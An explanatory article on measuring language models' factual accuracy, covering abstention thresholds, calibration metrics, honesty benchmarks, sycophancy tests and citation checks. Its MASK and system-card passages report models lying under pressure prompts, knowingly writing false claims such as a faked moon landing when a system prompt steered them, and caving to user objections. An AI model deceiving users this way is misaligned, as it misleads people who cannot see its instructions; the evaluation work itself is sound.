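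Finally, an evaluator can check which questions the model chooses to answer. If it abstains on 300 questions, the evaluator can compare those with the 300 answers that another measure of confidence rates lowest, and see which set contains fewer correct answers. Moon found this comparison unreliable because the result depended on the grader and on how the analysis treated answers that changed between prompts.

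All three are needed because a model can pass one and fail another. Two somewhat larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, responded clearly to the threshold when the prompt supplied a probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by only 3.4 and 2.6 percentage points, respectively.

A developer could instead apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert its response into a probability, and released the answer only if that probability exceeded the threshold. Coverage then fell as it should, from 46% of questions at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method clearly scored better than the "I abstain" line. But when Moon set the conversion on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, the method scored worse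 than the "I abstain" line at 75%, so a developer would need test questions like those the product's users ask. Training a model to follow the threshold, which a later section covers, had mixed results.

Moon's results are weak evidence about current chat products. The largest models in the study had 32 billion weights, probably far fewer than leading products have, and the four models that Kalai and colleagues tested did mostly abstain more at higher thresholds. With the "I abstain" line, abstention was already 93% at the lowest threshold, so it had little room to rise. A model that assigns nearly all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right could also follow the rule and show the same flat abstention rate, though it would be badly underconfident. The study is still good evidence that a higher abstention rate proves little by itself.

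### Users do not state penalties

Users rarely tell a model how sure it should be before answering, so plain questions are closer to real use, as Kalai and colleagues concede. A model might follow stated penalties perfectly in a test and still guess confidently when a user asks an ordinary question. An open rubric therefore measures only whether a model can adjust its caution when told the penalties.

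That ability is still useful, because operators can state a threshold in their product's instructions, though Moon's results suggest that they should then test whether the instruction works. Evaluators could also leave the threshold out of the questions and set a penalty for each from its context, to test whether the model recognises the stakes. They would have to agree on the penalties. None of these schemes gives proper credit to a reply such as "I would guess 1932", because they score replies only as right, wrong or abstaining.

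For a particular product, the most useful comparison is between users' questions as typed and the same questions with the product's actual instructions. In the earlier museum example, the model got 134 of 1,000 visitor questions wrong, and we can assume it answered the rest correctly. Suppose the museum now tells the model to abstain when unsure, and it declines 150 questions, of which it would have got 90 wrong and 60 right.

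| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 866 | 806 |
| Wrong | 134 | 44 |
| Abstained | 0 | 150 |
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 80.6% |
| Net score | 73.2 | 76.2 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 46.4 | 67.4 |

The instruction removes 60 right answers and 90 wrong ones, so it is worth keeping if a wrong answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a right answer does good. The museum would probably keep it, because a visitor who is told the wrong closing time may make a wasted journey, while one who is told "I don't know" can ask at the desk.

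## Check whether the model's stated confidence can be relied on

The museum's instruction to abstain when unsure works only if the model is less confident on the questions it gets wrong. To check this, a developer can record the model's confidence in each answer on a factual test and compare it with whether the answer was correct. The developer can also check whether the model keeps to its answer when a user or an operator pushes it towards another one.

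### Calibration and discrimination

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers given with 70% confidence are correct. Calibration matters if the product shows users how likely an answer is to be right. If somebody has to choose which answers to check, the model also needs good discrimination, which is the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones.

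The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts the answers into groups by confidence, then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Here n_g is the number of answers in a group and N is the total. The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared gap between the confidence p in each answer and the result y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

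Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower is better for both. The Brier score depends on discrimination as well as calibration, while AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. AUROC is the probability that the model was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong.

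Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, with these invented results:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Model A right | Model B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 14 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| ECE | | 0 | 0.16 |
| Brier score | | 0.178 | 0.242 |
| AUROC | | 0.73 | 0.50 |

Both models are 70% confident on average and right 70% of the time, so both look well calibrated overall. But B is right 70% of the time in every group, so its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. A curator who checks the 40 least confident answers will find 20 of A's 30 errors but only 12 of B's, the same as if she had picked at random. If the product releases only the 90% group and each error loses 3 points, A scores 24 and B scores −8, so it would be better to release none of B's answers.

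ECE reveals the problem with B, but it can miss an even simpler failure. A model that gives 70% confidence for every answer, and is right 70% of the time, has a perfect ECE of 0 but an AUROC of 0.5. Training a model to be calibrated risks causing this failure, and *CALIBER* (2026), which describes one such training method, checks that confidence does not collapse into "an uninformative average".

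The opposite problem is easier to fix. If A's stated confidence were 99%, 95% and 90% instead of 90%, 70% and 50%, its ECE would rise to about 0.25, but its AUROC would stay at 0.73. The developer could correct the figures using questions with known answers. A common method is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. With two options and a temperature of 2, 99% becomes 91% and 80% becomes 67%. The order of the answers stays the same, so no such correction could make B's confidence useful.

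These measures need more data than the example has. A model that is right 90% of the time will usually get between 32 and 40 answers right in a group of 40. With 400 answers, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points.

### Four ways to obtain a confidence figure

| Method | Extra cost | Main failure | Closed commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the token probabilities | Almost none | They depend on wording as well as belief | Only if the company supplies them |
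| Ask for a percentage | A few words | The figure is often too high | Yes |
| Ask whether a proposed answer is true, or P(True) | One short request | The model may approve its own mistake | Fully only with token probabilities |
| Compare repeated answers | Several more replies | The model may repeat the same mistake | Yes |

Token probabilities work best for multiple-choice questions, where the evaluator can read the probability of each option directly. In free text, a model that is confident in the answer 1932 may divide its probability among "1932", "In 1932" and "It opened in 1932". If a model reasons first and writes "so the answer must be 1932", it will then give 1932 a very high probability even if the reasoning was poor. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, obtained token probabilities for GPT-4o through OpenAI's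 API, but other closed models may not offer them.

Moon notes that earlier research found that models tend to overstate their confidence when asked to give it as a percentage. Kumaran's team instead had models choose one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and found that these choices separated right answers from wrong ones less well than token probabilities did.

To measure P(True), the evaluator shows the model its own answer in a fresh chat, asks whether it is correct and reads the probability of "yes". Moon asked twice with the options in both orders and averaged the results, which cancels out any preference for the first option. The evaluator still needs to convert the result as described in the previous section before using it as the probability that the answer is right. If a closed model's token probabilities are unavailable, the evaluator can ask several times and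 count how often the model answers "yes", but this is slower and less precise. For a related measure, P(IK), the evaluator asks the model whether it knows the answer before it gives one.

Agreement across samples is the share of repeated replies that give the same answer. Kalai and colleagues used two replies, the minimum. Ten replies give a finer scale but take ten times as much compute as one, and a person or program still has to decide whether "1932" and "the early 1930s" agree. If 7 out of 10 replies agree, the rate over many replies could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. A model that has learned a popular misconception may also give the same wrong answer all ten times.

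A developer with access to the model's weights can also estimate confidence from the activity inside the network. Kumaran and colleagues found that this activity contains more information about confidence than either the token probabilities or the model's own rating. Outside evaluators of closed models don't have access to it. They could start by testing two methods on several hundred questions, asking the model for a percentage and collecting five replies to each question. They could then use the method with the higher AUROC, or the cheaper one if the two are close.

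### How training changes confidence

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but much less closely after post-training. That result is now dated, and it doesn't apply to every model. Moon cites a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues in which models looked badly calibrated after reinforcement learning until the researchers adjusted a single temperature parameter. In that case, post-training had mostly distorted the scale of the models' confidence, which is relatively easy to fix.

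According to research reviewed in *DiCal* (2026), overconfidence is still common after post-training. Moon measured it in four families of open models using 500 multiple-choice questions. The gap between the models' average confidence and their accuracy grew by 9.3 percentage points from the stage that trains on example replies to the one that trains on preferences between replies.

The effect also depends on the training method and on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. The first learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions. The second used reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The third used on-policy distillation, in which the model wrote its own solutions and learned from the probabilities that the larger model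 gave to each token.

The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model favoured a few possible next tokens. They tested whether confidence measured before any reasoning could predict which problems the model would solve. They then had each version solve each problem many times, and compared final answers chosen by a vote among all the solutions with those chosen by a vote among the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four tests.

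| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Before reasoning, the reinforcement-learning version was usually more confident about the problems it went on to fail. On MATH500, the largest of the tests, its confidence had an AUROC of only 0.255. Yet it was the only trained version whose confidence helped to select finished solutions. After distillation, by contrast, confidence was useful at the start, but wrong solutions could later look more confident than right ones. When Li and colleagues ignored the unreliable parts of each solution, a vote among the top 5% of the reinforcement-learning version's solutions reached 63.5%, 6.1 points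 more than a vote among all of them.

The study tested a small model on mathematics problems, so its results may not carry over to a large assistant recalling facts. Its measure of confidence is also not a stated probability, so it can't show whether a model that says it is "80% sure" is right 80% of the time. It is still good evidence that developers should repeat confidence tests after every round of training and measure confidence at the point where the product will use it. Measuring confidence both before and after reasoning can also show whether the reasoning helped. *CALIBER* does this, and its 7-billion-weight model became 4.97 points more confident, on average, after reasoning that led to a correct answer. A later section covers training methods for calibration.

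### Does the model act on its confidence?

A confidence figure could be accurate without influencing whether the model answers. Kumaran and colleagues tested for this influence in four phases with GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. They turned SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions, using 1,000 to calibrate the probabilities and another 1,000 for the experiments.

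In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four answers, and the researchers recorded each model's confidence. The second phase added the option to abstain. Confidence in the first phase predicted which models abstained on which questions in the second. Its effect was roughly ten times as large as that of other factors, such as the kind of question or how easily a search could find related text. The models' own confidence ratings helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for token probabilities.

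The third phase tested cause and effect by changing Gemma's internal activity. The researchers took 25 questions that Gemma had answered correctly with high confidence (64% on average) and 25 that it had answered correctly with low confidence (29%), and calculated the average difference in internal activity between the two sets. They then added or subtracted this difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained less often when they added it and more often when they subtracted it. Since all 50 original answers were correct, the difference is unlikely to simply mark whether an answer is right.

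In the last phase, the prompt gave the models a confidence threshold for answering. They abstained more as it rose, but they didn't apply it exactly. Moon points out that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%. If a model's probabilities for four options add up to 100%, at least one option must have a probability of 25% or more, so the model should never have abstained at that threshold.

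The experiment shows that confidence influences abstention, at least in Gemma, but not that a model will abstain at a sensible level. The second-phase prompt also encouraged abstention by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Some of the wrong options were absurd, such as "Golden Gate" as the winner of a scientific award, so confidence on these questions may differ from confidence in ordinary conversation.

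### Separate lying from not knowing

All these measures assume that the model is trying to give its best answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests what happens when the model has a reason to say something else. MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each concerns a fact, such as the 2020 US poverty rate of 11.4%. A "pressure prompt" gives the model a reason to misstate that fact, for example in a press statement. The evaluator also asks about the fact three times without pressure and treats a consistent answer as the model's belief. For yes/no facts, the evaluator asks two indirect questions as a further check.

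A second model extracts the claim from each reply, and software compares the claims. These invented replies show how the scoring works:

| Belief without pressure | Claim under pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 11.4% | Honest and accurate |
| 11.4% each time | 4% | A lie, though the belief is accurate |
| 9% each time | 9% | Honest but inaccurate |
| 9% each time | 11.4% | A lie, though the claim is true |
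| 9%, then 12%, then 15% | 4% | No belief, so not a lie |
| 11.4% each time | Gives no figure | Evasion, so not a lie |

An ordinary factual test would mark the fourth reply correct and the third wrong. MASK gives accuracy a separate score.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarises the six forms the pressure takes. Some prompts invite the model to misstate a well-known fact, stand by an earlier falsehood or make up statistics. Others ask it to continue a misleading draft or write disinformation. In the sixth form, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) privately gives the model facts and encourages it to tell the user something different.

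Ren and colleagues tested 30 models, all since replaced. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). Knowing more therefore didn't make the models more honest, and the researchers think the differences probably came from design decisions and later training.

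The headline score, 100% minus the share of lies, has the same weakness as the "hallucination rate" in the last section, since a program that evaded every question would score 100%. No model in the main results was openly honest more than 46% of the time, so at least 27% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results must have been evasions or cases with no consistent belief. The automatic grading agreed with human labels on only 86.4% of a sample of 150.

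It is also debatable whether a model lies when it drafts a false press statement for a client. Arguably, the client is making the claim and the model is only a ghostwriter. But readers may still be deceived, and the benchmark excludes obvious fiction and role play by design. A developer can avoid part of this argument by separately examining cases where the model misleads its own user.

### False claims that the model considers harmless

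Later Claude models did much better on MASK. *Honesty & Hallucinations* lists honesty rates of 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 95.4% for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Claude Fable 5.1 but with looser safeguards for approved users, then reversed some of this progress. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, published in September, reports that Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It avoided contradicting its own beliefs on about 85% of the 904 public prompts, compared with about 91% for Mythos 5 and 95% for Opus 5. With that many prompts, the margin of error is only about 2 points, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

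Anthropic traced the decline to system prompts that steer the model towards false claims. Mythos 5.1 was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. These replies were lies by MASK's definition because the model recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false. It went along with the request because of the system prompt and because it judged the reply "low-harm".

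Going along may be reasonable if everybody knows that a chatbot is playing a conspiracy theorist, but users normally can't see the system prompt, so they may not know. The model can also misjudge harm because it doesn't know who will read the reply. Operators should test how the model handles false claims that matter in their own product. The museum could ask about a replica vase with and without an instruction to describe it as an original, then compare the answers.

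Results from a single honesty test don't carry over to every kind of honesty. In Anthropic's automated audit, where other models held thousands of test conversations with Mythos 5.1, it was somewhat more honest than earlier Claude models, less inclined to flatter or agree excessively, and less likely to say it had finished a task when it hadn't. Mythos 5.2 had replaced Mythos 5.1 by November, when Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the new version in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, so the 85% figure should not be applied to the current model.

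### Push back on right and wrong answers

Sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear, can lead a model to abandon a correct answer. In a pushback test, the evaluator asks a question, records the answer and then objects without offering evidence, as in "I don't think that's right." The evaluator needs to object to wrong answers as well as right ones, because otherwise a model that never changes its answer would get a perfect score.

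Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. After an objection, it changes 12 right answers to wrong ones and 8 wrong answers to right ones. Its accuracy falls only from 80% to 76%, even though 20 answers changed. Some answers change at random, so the evaluator also needs to ask the model neutrally to answer again and compare the results. If the model abandons only 2 right answers in that case, the objection probably accounts for 10 of the 12 it abandoned before, or 12.5% of the original 80.

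Some change is reasonable when a user doubts an answer, because the doubt is weak evidence of a mistake. Suppose users object to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After an objection, a model with 90% confidence in its answer should lower that to about 69% and keep the answer, perhaps with a hedge. A model with 60% confidence should lower it to about 27% and withdraw the answer. A model with good discrimination should therefore mostly give up its least confident answers. If it abandons its most confident answers just as readily, it is giving in to the user.

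Asking the same question again in a fresh chat helps to show why the model changed its answer. If it returns to its original answer there, it probably agreed with the user without having learned anything that would change its answer. The evaluator should also try objections that quote a reliable source, because a model that resists those is failing to respond to good evidence. These checks cover a single conversation. The audit after release covers whether answers stay the same from one day to the next.

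## Test long answers and answers based on web search

The tests described so far mark one short answer at a time. Most replies are longer, and a single reply can contain nineteen true statements and one false one. ChatGPT also searches the web by default, so a reply may combine information from the model's training with information from web pages. Evaluators split long replies into separate claims and check each one. If a reply cites web pages, they also check whether those pages support its claims.

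### Check one claim at a time

Two public sets of prompts made this method common. FActScore, from 2023, asks for biographies of notable people. LongFact, which researchers at Google DeepMind released in 2024, asks for detailed replies about particular people, places and other things, or about broad concepts. OpenAI used both to test GPT-5, and the procedure in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is detailed enough to copy:

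1. Split the reply. A model (OpenAI used o3) lists every factual claim that is relevant to the prompt.
2. Look up the evidence. Another copy of o3 receives the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the full reply, and searches the web.
3. Label each claim true, false or unsure.
4. Add up the labels and report the share of claims that are wrong.

Here is an invented reply about a fictional painter: "Clara Holm was born in Malmö in 1871. She studied in Paris under Léon Bonnat, came home in 1898 and founded an art school for women, which closed in 1914." It makes seven claims: her birthplace, her birth year, her study in Paris, her teacher, her return, the school's founding and its closing date. Suppose the grader finds five true and one false, and can't settle when the school closed. The error rate is 14% if the evaluator keeps the unsettled claim in the total without counting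 it as an error, 17% if the evaluator drops it and 29% if it counts as an error.

The measured error rate also depends on how the evaluator combines replies. If one reply has 1 wrong claim out of 2 and another has 1 out of 18, pooling the claims gives an error rate of 10%, but averaging the two replies' rates gives 28%. Readers need to know which method produced a published figure to interpret it.

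### Padding, omissions and unreliable graders

A model can lower its claim error rate by adding trivial claims. A reply with five claims, one of them wrong, has an error rate of 20%. Adding fifteen safe claims, such as that Holm was a painter and that she lived in Sweden, lowers the rate to 5% without correcting the error. OpenAI's instruction to list only relevant claims removes some of this padding, but "Holm was a painter" would still count because it is relevant to a biography.

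Omissions don't count at all. A reply about a painkiller may give the right dose, leave out the warning for people with liver disease and still have an error rate of zero. The researchers behind LongFact proposed a score that also rewards completeness:

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), where R = min(S/K, 1)

Here P is the share of claims that the evidence supports, S is the number of supported claims and K is the number a reader would want. With K set at 20, a reply with four true claims and no false ones scores 0.33, while one with 18 true and two false scores 0.90. The score counts important and trivial facts equally. Before seeing its product's replies, a developer can write a short list of facts that any good reply must contain, then count how many are missing.

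The graders can also be wrong. For a related test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI had people judge claims that its grader had extracted, and their judgments matched the grader's on 75% of them. When OpenAI reviewed the disagreements, it found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. This is somewhat reassuring, although OpenAI was reviewing a test of its own model.

Small grading errors matter most when a model is nearly always right. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 claims are wrong, and a grader catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the true claims. It will report 189 errors, an error rate of 1.9% instead of 1%, and more than half of the claims it flags will be true. If a new model then halves the real error rate to 0.5%, the measured rate falls only to about 1.4%. A developer should therefore have people check all the flagged claims, which are few, and a random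 sample of the rest.

### Longer answers are more likely to contain an error

If each claim has the same chance p of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a reply with n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance that a claim is wrong | 5 claims | 10 claims | 20 claims | 50 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 92.3% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 39.5% |
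| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4.9% |

If a model gets 99% of its claims right, almost 10% of its ten-claim replies and about 40% of its fifty-claim reports will contain at least one error.

This arithmetic explains an odd result in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI says this is because GPT-5.5 tends to make more claims per reply.

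Suppose GPT-5.4 made 10 claims per reply with a 1% error rate, and GPT-5.5 makes 12.5 with an error rate 23% lower, at 0.77%. The share of replies with an error falls from 9.6% to 9.2%, a relative drop of about 4%. The number of claims per reply has to rise by about a quarter to produce this pattern, whether the starting error rate is 1% or 10%. (This reads "23% more likely to be correct" as 23% fewer wrong claims. Taken literally, the phrase would be possible only if GPT-5.4 had been right on no more than 81% of its claims.)

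Whether the change helped users depends on what the extra claims were. In the example, the average reply contains 12.4 correct claims instead of 9.9, while the number of wrong claims stays about the same, at roughly one for every ten replies. This is a clear improvement for users who wanted the extra detail, but those who wanted only a date have more to read and almost the same chance of being misled.

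Errors often occur together. A model that confuses a councillor with a namesake may get the birth year, the degree and the career wrong in the same reply. Suppose 100 replies make ten claims each, and ten of the 1,000 claims are wrong. The claim error rate is 1%, but the share of replies with an error could be 10% if the errors are spread across ten replies, or 1% if they are all in one. An evaluator should therefore report both measures.

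### GPT-5 on ordinary ChatGPT conversations

Biographies and encyclopedic questions are only a small part of what people ask, so OpenAI also tested GPT-5 on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing on. A grading model with web access checked the answers for major and minor errors. The first three columns of figures below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart published with the system card, and the last is calculated from them.

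| Model | Wrong claims | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.34 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.12 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.01 |

The slower reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, replaced o3, and the faster gpt-5-main replaced GPT-4o. On average, replies from gpt-5-thinking contained 0.5 fewer correct claims than replies from o3, but also more than 0.75 fewer wrong claims, which is a good trade-off for almost any use.

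The result for gpt-5-main is less clear. It made 0.38 fewer wrong claims per reply than GPT-4o, but also 0.9 fewer correct ones. If all those correct claims were useful, the change was worthwhile only if a wrong claim does at least 2.4 times as much harm as a correct one does good. But the shorter replies may have left out facts that nobody needed, and the chart doesn't separate those from useful ones. Developers should publish the number of correct claims alongside the error rates, because a model could otherwise improve both error rates just by saying less.

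The share of wrong claims includes minor errors, such as a slightly wrong date, but the share of wrong replies counts only replies with a major error. So more than 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's replies probably contained a mistake.

OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the reasoning version did as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing on, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five fields: business research, finance and tax, law, academic essays, and news. If figures from the news site Aigazine are right, 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong overall, but 5.8% of its replies, or about one in seventeen, contained a major error.

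Readers shouldn't compare these figures with the August ones. For GPT-5's reasoning model, Aigazine reports that 1.1% of claims were wrong and 7.3% of replies had a major error, compared with 4.5% and 4.8% in the original chart. The two rates moved in opposite directions, possibly because the prompts, the grader or the way the grader splits replies changed. Any such change makes scores from different cards incomparable, so models can be ranked only if they were given the same test at the same time.

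### Newer models on harder conversations

For its 2026 models, OpenAI has mostly reported results on conversations it chose because they are difficult. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes three sets: conversations that depend heavily on facts, conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. The table gives the main results.

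| Model and date | Compared with | Conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.4 | User-flagged | 3% fewer replies with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | All three sets | Significantly fewer errors, especially on high-stakes questions |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.5 | User-flagged | Slightly fewer errors |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Error rates about 60% lower |
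| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | More than 60% lower on high-stakes questions, about 30% on the rest |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | User-flagged | Substantially fewer errors |

The July result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and the August results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a separate document for the versions that OpenAI put into ChatGPT that month. Sol made "slightly fewer" errors in the July test and 60% fewer in the August test, but the two tests compared different models. The July test compared Sol with OpenAI's previous reasoning model, while the August test compared a newer version of Sol with a fast model that spends little time reasoning and was therefore easier to beat.

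OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's advantage is largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. This matters for ordinary users, who often get a fast setting by default. OpenAI also found that the cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna improved similarly over their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

Error rates on OpenAI's set of flagged conversations are much higher than in ordinary use because users are more likely to flag replies that contain errors. Suppose 5% of 100,000 replies contain an error, and users flag one in ten of those but only one in a thousand of the correct ones. The flagged set then has 500 replies with an error and 95 without, so 84% are wrong instead of 5%. The questions in the set are unusually hard, and a new model will fail on many of them too. OpenAI warns against reading these rates as the error rate in the product.

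Choosing conversations this way can also make a new model look better than it is, because the set has many questions that earlier models got wrong but doesn't yet have those that only the new model gets wrong. The set also leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed.

OpenAI therefore separately measures how often a model repeats the exact error a user flagged. In July, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated those errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5, although it made only slightly fewer errors overall. Sol evidently still made other errors in the same conversations. A developer who retests only the reported errors would overestimate the improvement.

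These results are good evidence that OpenAI's models have continued to improve, but they don't show how often ChatGPT is wrong today. A 60% reduction could mean a fall from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%.

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" that probably doesn't fill this gap. Astra scores 4.2% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark seems to measure how often models misdescribe their own capabilities, because the announcement also says Astra is three times less likely than Sol to do this, which matches the ratio of the two scores. If so, a typical error would be claiming access to a tool the model lacks, and the 4.2% would not measure how often Astra gets dates or doses wrong.

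The number was also unstable. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI changed the scores to 2% and 9.4% within hours of first publishing them, then changed them back. OpenAI told her that such results vary by a few percentage points with the version and setup. That is fair, but two points is half of Astra's score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details" about the test and omits even the number of questions.

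### Run the same test with search on and off

Models with search tools score almost 100% on SimpleQA Verified, but its questions are easy to look up because their writers had to link to a page with the answer.

OpenAI tested long replies on the FActScore and LongFact prompts, with browsing on and with browsing off. In both settings, GPT-5's reasoning model made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3. Better searching therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement. Better recall can't be either, since the two models answered 55% and 54% of SimpleQA questions correctly without the web. More likely, GPT-5 became better at leaving out what it wasn't sure of. A model can omit a doubtful date from a biography without readers missing it, but it can't answer a short question without giving the particular fact requested.

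Comparing error rates from two different tests is a common mistake when measuring the benefit of search. The faster model, gpt-5-main, answered 47% of SimpleQA questions wrong without the web, and 9.6% of its claims were wrong in ordinary conversations with browsing on. The gap between these figures doesn't measure what search contributed, because the first is a share of deliberately hard questions and the second is a share of all claims.

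To measure that, a developer has to ask the same questions twice. Suppose the museum puts 300 visitor questions to its model with search off and then with search on, and marks a reply wrong if it contains any error:

| | Right with search | Wrong with search | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without search | 228 | 12 | 240 |
| Wrong without search | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Total | 273 | 27 | 300 |

With search, the share of wrong replies fell from 20% to 9%. These totals don't show that search corrected 45 replies and made 12 correct ones wrong. Those 12 are the first to read, because they show what search does badly.

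Developers who sell access to a model need results both with and without search for another reason. OpenAI notes that many requests through its API don't use browsing, so a score with search on may not apply to a customer's product.

### Three ways search can mislead

The model may rely on a poor source. Suppose a travel blog lists the museum's closing time as six, when it closes at five. If the model repeats this error and links to the blog, its reply is grounded but false.

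A citation may also fail to support the sentence beside it. The model might give the museum's correct closing time but link to a page about its café that doesn't mention when the museum closes. The visitor isn't misled, but can't use the link to check whether the time is right. Few users open the links, so this failure can go unnoticed for a long time.

The third failure is a wrong inference from a good source. The museum's own website may state that the museum bought a vase in 1905, and the model may write that the vase dates from 1905. The page is reliable, describes the right vase and contains the date 1905, so the error is hard to spot for a hurried reader or a grader that only looks for matching words.

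| Failure | Is the sentence true? | Does the cited page support it? | Check that finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor source | No | Yes | Compare the claim with independent evidence |
| Citation that doesn't support the sentence | Perhaps | No | Read the cited page |
| Wrong inference | Usually not | No, though it looks relevant | Read the exact passage |

A claim-level grader that searches the web can miss the first failure, because it may find the same travel blog and mark the claim true. OpenAI used graders of this kind to measure the low error rates it reports with browsing on, so those rates are least convincing on subjects where many websites copy the same mistake. For its most important questions, a developer should write down in advance which sources will determine the correct answer.

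### Test whether citations support the text

Evaluators usually measure citation support in two ways. Citation recall is the share of sentences that the linked pages fully support, and citation precision is the share of links that support the sentence they accompany. Suppose a reply has ten sentences and twelve links. If the linked pages fully support seven of the sentences, recall is 70%, and if nine of the links support their sentences, precision is 75%. A model can raise recall by attaching more links to every sentence, but precision will then usually fall.

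In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check four early products, all now long out of date, that answered questions with citations. On average, the citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence beside them.

Wu and colleagues (2025) tested medical answers in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. When GPT-4o used web search, about 30% of its individual statements lacked support in the cited sources, and nearly half of its replies contained at least one unsupported statement. If each statement had the same independent chance of being unsupported, even among replies with only three statements, 66% would have contained an unsupported one. The unsupported statements must therefore have been concentrated in certain replies, perhaps those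 for which the search had found little. A product could look for such replies and warn the user or search again.

Google's FACTS suite, which Cheng and colleagues describe, uses two tests for this problem. One of them, FACTS Search, gives every model the same search tool, so the scores reflect how well a model searches and uses the results rather than which search engine its developer owns. Many questions require several searches. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, so misidentifying any of them makes the answer wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8%, failing about one question in six.

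FACTS Grounding gives the model a long document instead of having it search. The model is asked to do something with the document, such as summarise it or answer a question about it, and told to rely only on that text. Graders first decide whether the reply properly addresses the request, so that a model can't score well with a short, evasive answer. They then fail any reply that contains a claim the document doesn't support. This rule is strict for long replies because they have more chances to include an unsupported claim.

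FACTS Grounding treats each document as correct, so a high score doesn't show that a model can recognise a bad one. FACTS Search checks the final answer but not the links, so a model can pass with citations that don't support its answer. A product that shows its sources also needs a citation test.

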